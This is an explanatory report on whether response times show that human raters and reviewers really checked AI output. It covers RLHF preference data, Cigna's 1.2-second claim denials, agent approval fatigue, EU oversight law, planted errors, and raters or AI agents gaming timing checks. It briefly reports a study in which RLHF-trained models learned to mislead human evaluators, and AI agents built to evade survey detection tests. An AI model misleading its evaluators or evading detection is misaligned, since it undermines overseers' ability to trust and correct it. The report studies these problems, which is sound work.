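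| Kaufmann and colleagues, simulation | Preferences between artificial items | Simulated | No human decisions | Yes |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Pairs of AI answers | Real | Minutes | No |

The MultiPref result deserves more weight than the others for anyone deciding whether to use response times in training a chatbot. It is the only one in the table that involves people judging AI text, and it tested whether the reward model improved on an independent benchmark. However, it comes from a single dataset, and the recorded times include more than the time people spent deciding.

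Chang and colleagues got slightly more encouraging gains from mouse data, but they combined reading time with scrolling and cursor position, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of response time.

### Were the extra questions to blame?

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's annotation form hid the signal in its response times. Besides choosing the better answer, raters had to compare the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, say how strong their preference was and justify their judgments, and the recorded time covers all of this. A rater who saw at once that answer A was better might still have spent a long time explaining why.

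Time spent on the rest of the form could produce a result as weak as the one they found. They used agreement among raters as a proxy for preference strength, and its correlation with response time was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within individual raters. Suppose the correlation between agreement and the time spent on the choice itself was −0.3, roughly the strength of the link between time and disagreement among Burleigh's expert scorers. If the time spent on the rest of the form had five times the standard deviation, and varied for unrelated reasons, the correlation with total time would shrink to $-0.3/\sqrt{1+5^2}\approx-0.06$.

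Text length may also explain part of the link between response time and agreement. Individual raters tended to take longer on longer texts (a within-rater correlation of 0.47), and raters agreed slightly less on those texts. When the researchers compared only texts of similar length, the correlation between time and agreement weakened from −0.08 to −0.05. Some of the little information in the response times was therefore about length, which a developer can measure without timing anyone.

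The reading speeds that de Langis and colleagues recorded also suggest that the form may not be the only problem. These speeds exclude time spent filling in a form, yet their correlation with disagreement was only about 0.05. The measure may have missed pauses caused by hard choices, but it gives no sign of a strong relationship.

Agreement between raters is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person prefers an answer. A rater may feel strongly about a political answer that divides everyone else, and so choose quickly. Such cases would weaken the correlation between response time and agreement even if response times tracked individual preferences well. They wouldn't by themselves explain the poor benchmark score, although strong preferences that other people don't share may be of little use on a general benchmark.

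Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying a simpler procedure in which raters only choose between two answers. A good test would randomly assign raters to this short form or to the full MultiPref form and have both groups judge the same pairs. The short form would record when each rater chose, before any other question appeared. If the extra questions weaken the relationship between response time and agreement among other raters, that relationship should be stronger in the short-form group. With 3,000 independent judgments per group, the researchers would usually detect a change in the correlation from −0.08 to −0.16.

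They would then need to train reward models on the short-form data. On a separate benchmark, the response-time version should beat the Bradley-Terry model, a random order, and a version that ranks judgments by text length, since otherwise a word count would work just as well. If it failed these comparisons despite clean timestamps, the form couldn't be the reason, and developers would do better to spend the money on second opinions.

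## Does time spent show that a person really checked an AI's output?

A reviewer approves, corrects or rejects something an AI has proposed, such as a label, a decision or a command. Approving often takes a single click, so the record looks the same whether or not the reviewer checked the output. The time taken may be the only other trace, and in one American lawsuit it has become evidence of whether doctors reviewed claims at all.

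### 1.2 seconds per claim

The health insurer Cigna built a system called PxDx that compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the test or treatment isn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor employed by Cigna signs off. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

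Because the doctors signed off in batches, 1.2 seconds isn't the time they spent on any particular claim. A doctor who studied one claim for two minutes and ignored the next 99 would have the same average. But the average does limit how many claims could have had a proper look. If a share $s$ of the claims took at least $t$ seconds each, the average must be at least $st$, so

$$s \le \frac{1.2}{t}.$$

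At most 12% of the claims can have had ten seconds of attention, and at most 2% a full minute.

The number of denials provides a check that doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a company spreadsheet. If she had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim. Two colleagues together denied more than 143,000 over a similar period, so the 1.2-second average mostly reflects the work of three people.

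Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say Cigna's doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing two years later, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not provide another figure. It said that the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and that relying on policies written in advance made their reviews efficient. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

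A second or two may be enough to confirm that a code is on a list, so efficiency is a reasonable defence if that is the only question. But the software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who looks only at them is repeating its work. A doctor can add something by considering facts that the codes leave out. In one case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer then read the patient's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One reversal doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong, and appeals wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

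How long a proper review takes depends on the decision. A later story by the same two outlets, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Some Cigna doctors complained that this was too short to do a good job.

### What the court made of the figure

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Under California law, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, but Judge Dale Drozd was not persuaded. He wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".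 Courthouse News reported that he also found that leaving the decision to software as long as a medical director "pushes the button" was contrary to the wording of the insurance plan.

The order treats time as evidence of whether a review took place, but it doesn't establish that the doctors took 1.2 seconds. Cigna had asked the court to dismiss the case, so at this stage Drozd had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a breach of the law. He dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits, but let some of the patients continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. Three of the six patients could not pursue those claims because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they offered none in reply.

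Two named plaintiffs remained after the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12. By later that month, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses. They proposed October 29 as the plaintiffs' deadline for asking to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's documents may eventually show how it measured the 1.2 seconds. A log of open screens would support different conclusions than a batch time divided by the number of claims.

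### Equal time on right and wrong suggestions

The Cigna reviews were so short that little checking was possible. Experiments can test whether time is informative when reviewers take long enough to do the work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggested values themselves and planted errors in some, so they knew the right answers.

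People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. They averaged 55 seconds whether or not their own verdict was accurate. Across participants, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04).

The same researchers got a different result when they sorted people into four groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. People who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. One possible reason for the difference is that a few very long times, such as those that include breaks, can hide a relationship in a simple correlation but have little effect once the times are grouped. Time may therefore help to identify people who review too quickly overall, even though it couldn't separate good verdicts from bad ones on average.

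The type of error mattered far more. Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke the task's rules about what counts as a valid figure. On one table, the suggestion was right but seemed to break a rule, and only 21% of reviewers accepted it. A reviewer can spot a typing error by comparing two numbers carefully, but one who has misunderstood a rule may apply it wrongly however long they look.

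Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they called a suggestion wrong, and they called fewer suggestions wrong than the other half did. Beck and colleagues interpret this as people avoiding extra work. People who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because most people were already trying or because the bonus was too small.

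### When faster reviews are better

In other settings, reviewers have done better work in less time. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Half of the participants saw the edges of each box coloured from blue to red according to how unsure the model was of the edges' positions. The researchers scored each corrected box by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover.

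| | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own boxes | 86.9% | – |
| Reviewers without colours | 88.3% | 26.7 |
| Reviewers with colours | 89.0% | 24.8 |

Reviewers who saw the colours improved the model's boxes about 50% more than the others did, and took 7% less time. The evidence for the time saving is weaker. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if one assumes in advance that the colours can't slow people down, though the evidence is stronger for the harder images. The gain in quality also shrinks, and could be due to chance, once the analysis adjusts for how good the model's boxes were to begin with, but it remains statistically significant for the harder images.

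The record of edits shows that reviewers without colours mostly adjusted boxes that the model was sure about and left the doubtful ones alone, while reviewers with colours did the opposite. This change probably accounts for the improvement, but it isn't visible in the total time. Reviewers who trust the colours will also spend less effort on boxes that the model is confident about, so they may miss more of its confident mistakes.

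When there is no right answer, it is harder to judge whether a faster review is better. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos and label them as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five that already contained an AI's suggestions.

| Measure | From scratch | With suggestions |
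|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 s | 146 s |
| Agreement between annotators (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread in when events start | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread in when events end | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variation in the number of events marked | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Variety of event labels | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The AI's suggestions cut the average time by 23%. Annotators agreed more about when events began and ended but less about how many there were, and they remained almost as divided over what the events meant. This suggests the AI mainly saved them the work of marking out segments. But with 18 volunteers, the study could easily have missed a small loss of minority views.

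Higher agreement isn't evidence of better checking here, because everyone who saw the suggestions had the same starting point. The edits are more useful evidence. Annotators left 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and gave 50% a new label, so they were not approving everything. They also never deleted a suggestion, which Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge could mean that they were adjusting the AI's version of events instead of forming their own. An edit proves that the reviewer acted on an item, but an unchanged item could be one the reviewer checked and found correct or one they never looked at.

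### Why careful readers miss errors

To catch an error, a reviewer must first look at the faulty part and then recognise that it is wrong:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{recognise} \mid \text{look}).$$

Spending longer mostly raises the chance that a reviewer looks at the faulty passage, which is only the first step in catching an error. A reviewer who looks at the passage 90% of the time and recognises the error in 30% of those cases catches 27% of errors. Reading every word would raise that figure only to 30%, while training that doubled recognition would raise it to 54%. Extra time can also improve recognition, but only if the reviewer uses it to learn more about the output, for example by running the code or looking up a source.

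A persuasive answer lowers the second probability. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models were small by current standards, and people with unlimited time might have done better. But three minutes is 150 times the Cigna doctors' reported average and longer than any plausible cutoff for a rapid guess.

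Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe shortcuts that let such errors through. They cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are not necessarily quick. A reviewer may spend several minutes reading a well-organised answer with twenty references without opening any of them.

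### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and often ask the user for permission along the way. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of these requests, and when the company planted a dangerous command, most of its paid testers let it through.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that routine approval gradually makes people worse reviewers. The user is supposed to supervise the agent while trying to get a job done, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Their skills may also fade as the agent takes over the work, leaving them less able to recognise a mistake. The position paper draws on other research, some of it on older kinds of automation, so it supports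 the general concern better than any particular estimate of how fast reviewers get worse.

Timing is especially weak evidence here because a user may review the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said. A developer might study the plan for ten minutes and then approve each command in a second. The log would include a long review, but a dangerous command that departed from the plan could still get through. For approvals, it would be more informative to record what was on the screen, such as whether the user expanded a long command before allowing it.

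The same paper recommends deliberate friction at important moments and rotating reviewers before they tire. Friction can be a compulsory ten-second wait, but this makes response times harder to interpret because every approval then takes at least ten seconds, even if the user spends the wait looking elsewhere. Asking the user to state what the command will delete would add a similar delay and produce an answer that someone could check.

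### What the law asks for

European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions but doesn't define that involvement by time spent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 add that the human involvement must be meaningful. Under them, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

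Review time could be evidence under this test, though the guidelines set no minimum. If the relevant data fill three pages and the reviewer took two seconds, the reviewer can't have considered them all. A ten-minute review would show much less, because the reviewer might have had no power to change the outcome.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and override or stop it. These requirements mostly concern what a person can do, so a company could meet them on paper while its reviewers approve everything. The Act comes closest to recording review time in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.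 Logs for these systems must include when each use started and ended and who verified the result, but the times cover the use of the system, which may be much longer than the verification.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that many AI agents won't count as high-risk, and they consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. An ordinary coding assistant's permission requests would probably fall outside Article 14.

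The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in a 2025 paper that common assumptions about what human overseers of automated decisions can achieve are too optimistic. The paper is advice and creates no new legal test. The Cigna order goes further than Article 14 or Article 22 in one respect, because it bases a conclusion about oversight directly on the seconds spent on each decision.

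### Planting errors in the queue

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Airports have long done this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Planted errors are the review equivalent of gold items. They measure detection directly, while time spent measures at most one condition for detection.

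They also allow an estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch a share $s$ of the planted errors and find $n$ real ones, and the two kinds are equally hard to spot, then the number of real errors they missed is about

$$n\,\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and find 120 real ones, they have probably missed about 30 more real ones. But with only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which means they could have missed between about 15 and 59. If one item in 100 is planted, a reviewer who handles 100 items a day needs 50 working days to see 50 planted items, so the method gives results for a team much sooner than for an individual.

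The estimate fails if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught 82% of mistyped numbers but 31% of rule-breaking errors. If an organisation planted only mistyped numbers while its AI made 100 rule-breaking errors, reviewers with these detection rates would find 31 and miss 69, but the formula would give about 7 missed errors. Planted errors should therefore copy mistakes that the AI has really made, as Beck and colleagues' did, and the organisation should report the results separately for each type of error.

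Reviewers who reject everything will catch every planted error, so an organisation also has to check how often they reject correct items. It must prevent planted errors from doing damage too. In a queue of agent commands, for example, the software must block a planted dangerous command even if the reviewer approves it. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a queue with many planted errors may keep reviewers more alert than usual. A detection rate measured during a short audit may therefore not hold once the audit ends.

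Planted errors can also show whether time is worth recording for a particular task. The organisation needs to compare how long reviewers spent on planted errors they caught with how long they spent on similarly difficult ones they missed. It should stop the clock at the reviewer's first click, because rejecting an item often involves typing an explanation, which would add to the recorded time. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they look at for more than ten seconds and 5% of the rest, a quick approval is a good reason to send the item to a second person. Anthropic's test with planted commands would allow this comparison if the company had also published how long each prompt was on screen.

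## What happens when raters know that their timing counts?

If raters learn that approvals under ten seconds go to a second person, some will wait eleven seconds. The log then records a longer viewing time, but those raters may have spent it reading email. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to influence it. For raters, the reason may be pay, access to further work, or a wish to influence what the model learns.

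Suppose raters rush 200 of 1,000 judgments and get 50% of those right, compared with 90% of the other 800. At first, a ten-second threshold separates the two groups perfectly. If the raters then wait until ten seconds have passed before submitting 150 of the rushed judgments, the accuracy of judgments that pass the threshold falls from 90% to 84%. If they do this for all 200, it falls to 82%, the accuracy of the whole batch, and passing the threshold is no longer evidence of quality. The labels are as accurate as before, but the average time has gone up, so the raters appear to be taking more care.

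A developer who validates a timing measure before it is used can't assume that it will keep working once raters know that their timing counts. How it fails depends on the rule. A minimum time gives raters a reason to wait before answering, while a rule that gives faster answers more weight encourages them to click immediately.

### Waiting out a minimum time

Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, studied what people do when software makes them wait. They used a German test of occupational skills that ignored any click on the "next" button during a question's first two seconds. The test takers were 304 vocational students, for whom the results had no consequences, and 1,251 job seekers, whose results counted towards finding them work. Among the students, 43% clicked within those two seconds at least once, compared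 with 19% of the job seekers.

The delay rarely made anyone reconsider. In about nine out of ten cases in both samples, people who had clicked too early clicked "next" again without going back to the question. On average, they did so about three seconds after their first attempt. The study had no comparison group without the delay, so it can't show how many people the delay discouraged from rushing in the first place. Of the students' click-throughs, 59% left the question blank, which a rating task may not allow.

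The blocked clicks identified some rushed answers that response times would have missed. Even when the researchers measured response times from the first blocked click, 11–17% of the students' click-throughs took long enough to pass the time thresholds. A developer who imposes a wait should therefore log clicks made during it. The test takers didn't seem to learn to avoid clicking early, but they had little reason to, since doing so carried no penalty.

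Warning people takes less time than delaying them, but it may achieve just as little. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 812 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no warning, read one, or type it out. The warning said that the survey could detect careless answers and that anyone caught would lose their pay.

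Reading the warning made no significant difference to any of nine measures of carelessness. Typing it out improved five of them, but only by 0.16 to 0.25 standard deviations, and two of those gains weren't significant in a more robust test. Neither version changed the time people spent per page. More people gave up when they had to type the warning, leaving 229 in that group compared with 289 and 294 in the others, so some of the improvement may come from careless people leaving.

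The warning didn't mention timing, so workers had nothing specific to fake. Raters who know the actual minimum time can meet it by waiting a few seconds instead of reading, which may take a minute.

### Clicking at once to gain influence

Echenique and colleagues give each choice more weight the faster it is made. In their simulations, the boundary is 1.25, and a rater with no preference takes about 1.6 time units to answer. A careless click after 0.1 time units then gets a weight of 11.7, about 25 times the 0.47 given to a considered answer after 1 unit.

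Such large weights do little harm when raters are honest, because such short times almost never occur. If the drift-diffusion model is right, a rater with no preference answers within 0.1 time units about 15 times in 100,000, and a rater with a drift of 1 does so about 28 times in 100,000. But any rater can answer that fast by not reading. To exploit the formula, a rater only needs to know that fast answers count for more.

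Suppose every honest rater has a drift of 0.25 towards answer X, and 2% of all judgments are clicks on answer Y after 0.1 time units. The clicks might come from people who want Y to win, or from people who always click on the left in an interface that always puts Y there. The estimated average is

$$0.98\times0.25-0.02\times11.7 = 0.011,$$

so 2% of the judgments have cancelled out nearly all of the honest preference. Slightly more would make Y the apparent favourite. If the developer counted only choices, X would lose its majority only once such clicks made up 23% of the judgments.

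This calculation assumes that the developer knows the boundary. Estimating it from the same data would let the clicks distort the result more. Echenique and colleagues prove that their basic estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious raters when raters differ in caution. With 5,000 judgments and the same 2% of clicks, their improved estimate of the boundary would fall from 1.25 to about 1.07. The weight of an answer given after 1 time unit would then halve to 0.24, while a click's weight would fall only to 9.8. Each click would count about 40 times as much as the slower answer, and the overall estimate would tip slightly towards Y.

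### Limiting the damage

A developer can ignore very fast answers or cap the weights. The table shows the effect of each in the example if the boundary is known. It assumes that clickers adapt by waiting exactly 0.2 time units when the developer ignores answers faster than that.

| Defence | Share of clicks that reverses the result | Error in the estimate when everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | None |
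| Ignore answers under 0.2 time units | 4.0% | 9% too low |
| Cap the weight at 3 | 6.9% | 10% too low |

Ignoring short times loses very little if the cutoff is low enough. Echenique and colleagues use such a cutoff when they correct for non-decision time, and prove that the loss disappears as the cutoff shrinks towards zero. In the example, a cutoff of 0.1 lowers the honest estimate by 0.3%. A cutoff of 0.2 removes 1% of honest answers but lowers the estimate by 9%, because those answers carry large weights. Anyone who waits until just after the 0.2 cutoff also benefits, because the weight there is still 5.5.

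A cap of 3 removes the incentive to be extremely fast, since every answer under about 0.33 time units gets the same weight. However, it distorts strong preferences most, making a drift of 0.25 look 10% weaker and a drift of 2 look 17% weaker. Measuring strong preferences is the main reason to use response times, so a strict cap gives up much of the benefit.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of a rater's own response times, so an extremely fast click counts no more than any other time ranked first. When judgments are ranked in groups of two, the faster one initially has four times as much effect on the reward model as the slower one, however small or large the gap between them. Raters who rush every judgment gain no extra influence, because half of their judgments still rank second.

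However, the method discards the size of the difference between times, which may contain real information about preference strength. Raters can also still manipulate the order. Someone who wants the model to prefer a particular style can answer quickly when that style is at stake and respond slowly to everything else. Detecting this would require checking whether a rater's speed depends on the content more than other raters' speed does, but a rater who sincerely loves that style might show the same pattern.

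### When the rater is a program

An automated agent can answer as quickly or slowly as its operator wants, so plausible timing doesn't prove that a person did the work. Westwood (2025) demonstrated the problem in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, using an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed standard quality checks. Researchers have since disagreed about how often this happens in practice.

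Some possible evidence comes from *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, in which Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined the reaction times of 39 people recruited through the platform Prolific for a simple reaction task. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses and vary more in conditions where they are slower, and each tends to resemble the ones just before it. Several participants' times lacked some of these features and looked more like random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

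Nobody established whether those participants were bots, and the suspicious features didn't all occur in the same people. If each of the three checks wrongly flagged 5% of people, a group of 39 would produce about six flags by chance. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that this letter and Westwood's work overstate the threat and confuse different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that found little contamination so far. Two of that study's authors also work for Prolific. An outside researcher called the study rigorous but considered fraud by people the broader problem.

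The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one test |
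|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6–19.6% |
| A panel drawn from MTurk | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents built to evade unknown tests | 100% |
| Agent built with full knowledge of the tests | 0% |

The last figure covers four of the tests, because the agent's designer didn't try to evade the fifth. Prolific's rate is close enough to the in-person rate that the difference could be chance. The higher rates elsewhere aren't all due to agents, since people working at home may paste text or look up answers.

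The most effective single test checked typing for signs such as unnaturally even keystrokes. It flagged every commercial agent given only simple instructions and none of the people tested in person. It would be much less useful for rating tasks where people only click A or B. The tests were less reliable when a person helped the agent. With human help, one commercial agent failed only 67% of the time, although a flaw in the survey design may have lowered that figure.

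People who use a chatbot for some of their answers are harder to identify. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasting and tab switches. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, though they couldn't confirm who had used one.

Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected chatbot use, but the answers got worse. Removing the easiest shortcut apparently didn't make people willing to do the work. Some of the reduction may be an artefact, because pasting was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify chatbot use.

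### Do secrecy and audits solve the problem?

Defenders of these measures can reply that they only need to make faking more trouble than honest work, which they can do by combining several signals, keeping the thresholds secret and auditing raters at random. Zhang and colleagues' results give this reply some support. The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes, and it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1.

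That protection may not last. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that the cost of running agents is falling rapidly and that operators learn from every published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Rating AI output can also pay better than a short survey. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, so if an undetectable agent cost the same to run on that task, its cost would have to fall by only about half for the operator to break even.

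Combining signals helps because a cheat has to fake all of them consistently. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use shows up in patterns across a person's answers as well as in single answers. But each extra test can also flag honest people. Using all five tests instead of the typing test alone raised the share of participants flagged from 1.5% to 6.0% on Prolific and from 0% to 2.4% among people tested in person, so around half of the extra flags on Prolific could be false alarms.

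Secrecy seems to matter a great deal, since agents built without knowledge of the tests always failed and the one built with it never did. However, that agent's designer could also practise on the survey repeatedly, so knowledge of the tests may not fully explain its success. Practice can also reveal secret time limits. If the software reports at once whether an answer was too fast, a rater can find a limit between 0 and 64 seconds to within a second in six tries, by halving the range each time. Delaying the feedback prevents this, but honest raters then learn too late that something is wrong.

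Secrecy also harms honest raters. A fast reader who loses work because of a hidden limit can't tell what went wrong or show that the limit was unreasonable. Others may slow down to be safe, which makes the work more expensive and response times less informative. If the developer turns to cameras or identity checks instead, some people will refuse to take part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect refusals to be most common among groups such as undocumented workers and political minorities, and losing them would bias any dataset meant to represent the public's preferences.

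Random audits don't depend on a secret limit. Suppose a rater saves an amount $c$ by rushing an item, the developer audits a share $a$ of items, an audit catches a rushed judgment with probability $d$, and the penalty is $L$. Rushing doesn't pay if

$$a\,d\,L > c.$$

For example, a rater paid $15 an hour who spends 30 seconds on an item instead of 90 saves 25 cents' worth of time. If the developer audits 2% of items and catches 80% of the rushed ones it audits, the penalty for each one caught has to be at least $15.63, or about an hour's pay, to offset that gain.

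If audits also wrongly flag 5% of careful judgments as careless, an honest rater will pay that penalty about once every 25 hours and lose 4% of their earnings. Auditing more items allows a smaller penalty but leaves the average loss unchanged, because the loss depends on the ratio of false alarms to correct detections. Careful raters often disagree about preferences, so an audit that relied on a second opinion would wrongly flag far more than 5% of careful preference judgments.

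Planted errors and gold items are better audits than timing, because a rater can't pass them just by waiting. Developers have to keep replacing them, since raters may recognise old ones or share the answers. A developer who used planted errors to validate a time limit should repeat the validation once raters know about the limit.

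## Is it fair and lawful to monitor raters in this way?

Logging response times means monitoring people at work, and a rater can lose pay or future tasks because of a wrong conclusion. But other ways of checking raters also impose on them. If one item in ten is a gold item, a tenth of their work produces no new data, and webcams or identity checks intrude on their homes. Logging response times takes no extra effort from raters. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) lists behaviour during a task alongside gold items, past work and workers' personal attributes as ways to estimate performance. Behaviour is arguably a fairer basis than personal attributes, because raters have more control over it.

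Monitoring can also protect honest raters from cheats, since a developer who can't tell which raters did the work may cut everyone's pay or leave the platform. Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms*, logged more than 670,000 actions by 547 MTurk workers who were paid to forecast political events. They grouped workers with similar sequences of clicks, then compared the groups on how far their forecasts were from the crowd's average, how often they copied that average, and how readable their explanations were. One group did poorly on all three. The method needs no answer key, but a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd may be right, and one who enters the crowd's average may sincerely agree with it. The researchers suggest using the results to improve training and incentives as well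 as to find workers who do poor work.

Response times can also show that a job is underpaid. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for ten comparisons, which averaged 356 words each, including the prompt. At the pace they recorded, reading every word would take almost 20 minutes, so a thorough rater would earn about $9 an hour, or less if the tutorial is counted. They advise anyone who uses their interface to adjust pay for the slower reading. A developer who keeps only the labels can't check what raters earn per hour.

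### What monitoring does to workers

Workers' accounts suggest they worry a great deal about unfair rejection. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 comments by MTurk workers and identified rejected work as a major risk. Workers blamed unfair rejections on unclear instructions, technical faults and dishonest clients, and had little recourse. Some protected themselves by avoiding clients they didn't know. A hidden time limit would give workers another reason to be wary.

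Research on other kinds of work finds small harms from monitoring and no clear gain in performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with behaviour that harms the employer. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time.

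These averages don't settle the question for raters. A developer may monitor raters only to learn which labels to trust, not to improve their work. The effects probably also depend on the method of monitoring. A log of seconds per item is less intrusive than a webcam, but a rater who loses pay because of the log may object to it just as much.

### Who bears the mistakes?

Timing rules will make more errors for some groups of raters than for others. Threshold methods for rapid guessing have misclassified more answers from people who weren't native speakers of the test's language, and rules against slow answers can do the same. Suppose a rule flags the slowest 5% of first-language readers, and log times have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier worked example. The same rule would flag about 14% of equally careful second-language readers who typically take a third longer.

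Response-time checks can wrongly flag disabled raters as too slow or too fast. Someone with dyslexia may read slowly, while an experienced user of a screen reader, which reads text aloud, may listen much faster than most people read and look like a rapid guesser. People who navigate by keyboard leave no cursor path and can't use a page that reveals text only under the cursor. A developer who tests a measure on a narrow group won't discover these problems. De Langis and colleagues, for example, admitted only native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95%.

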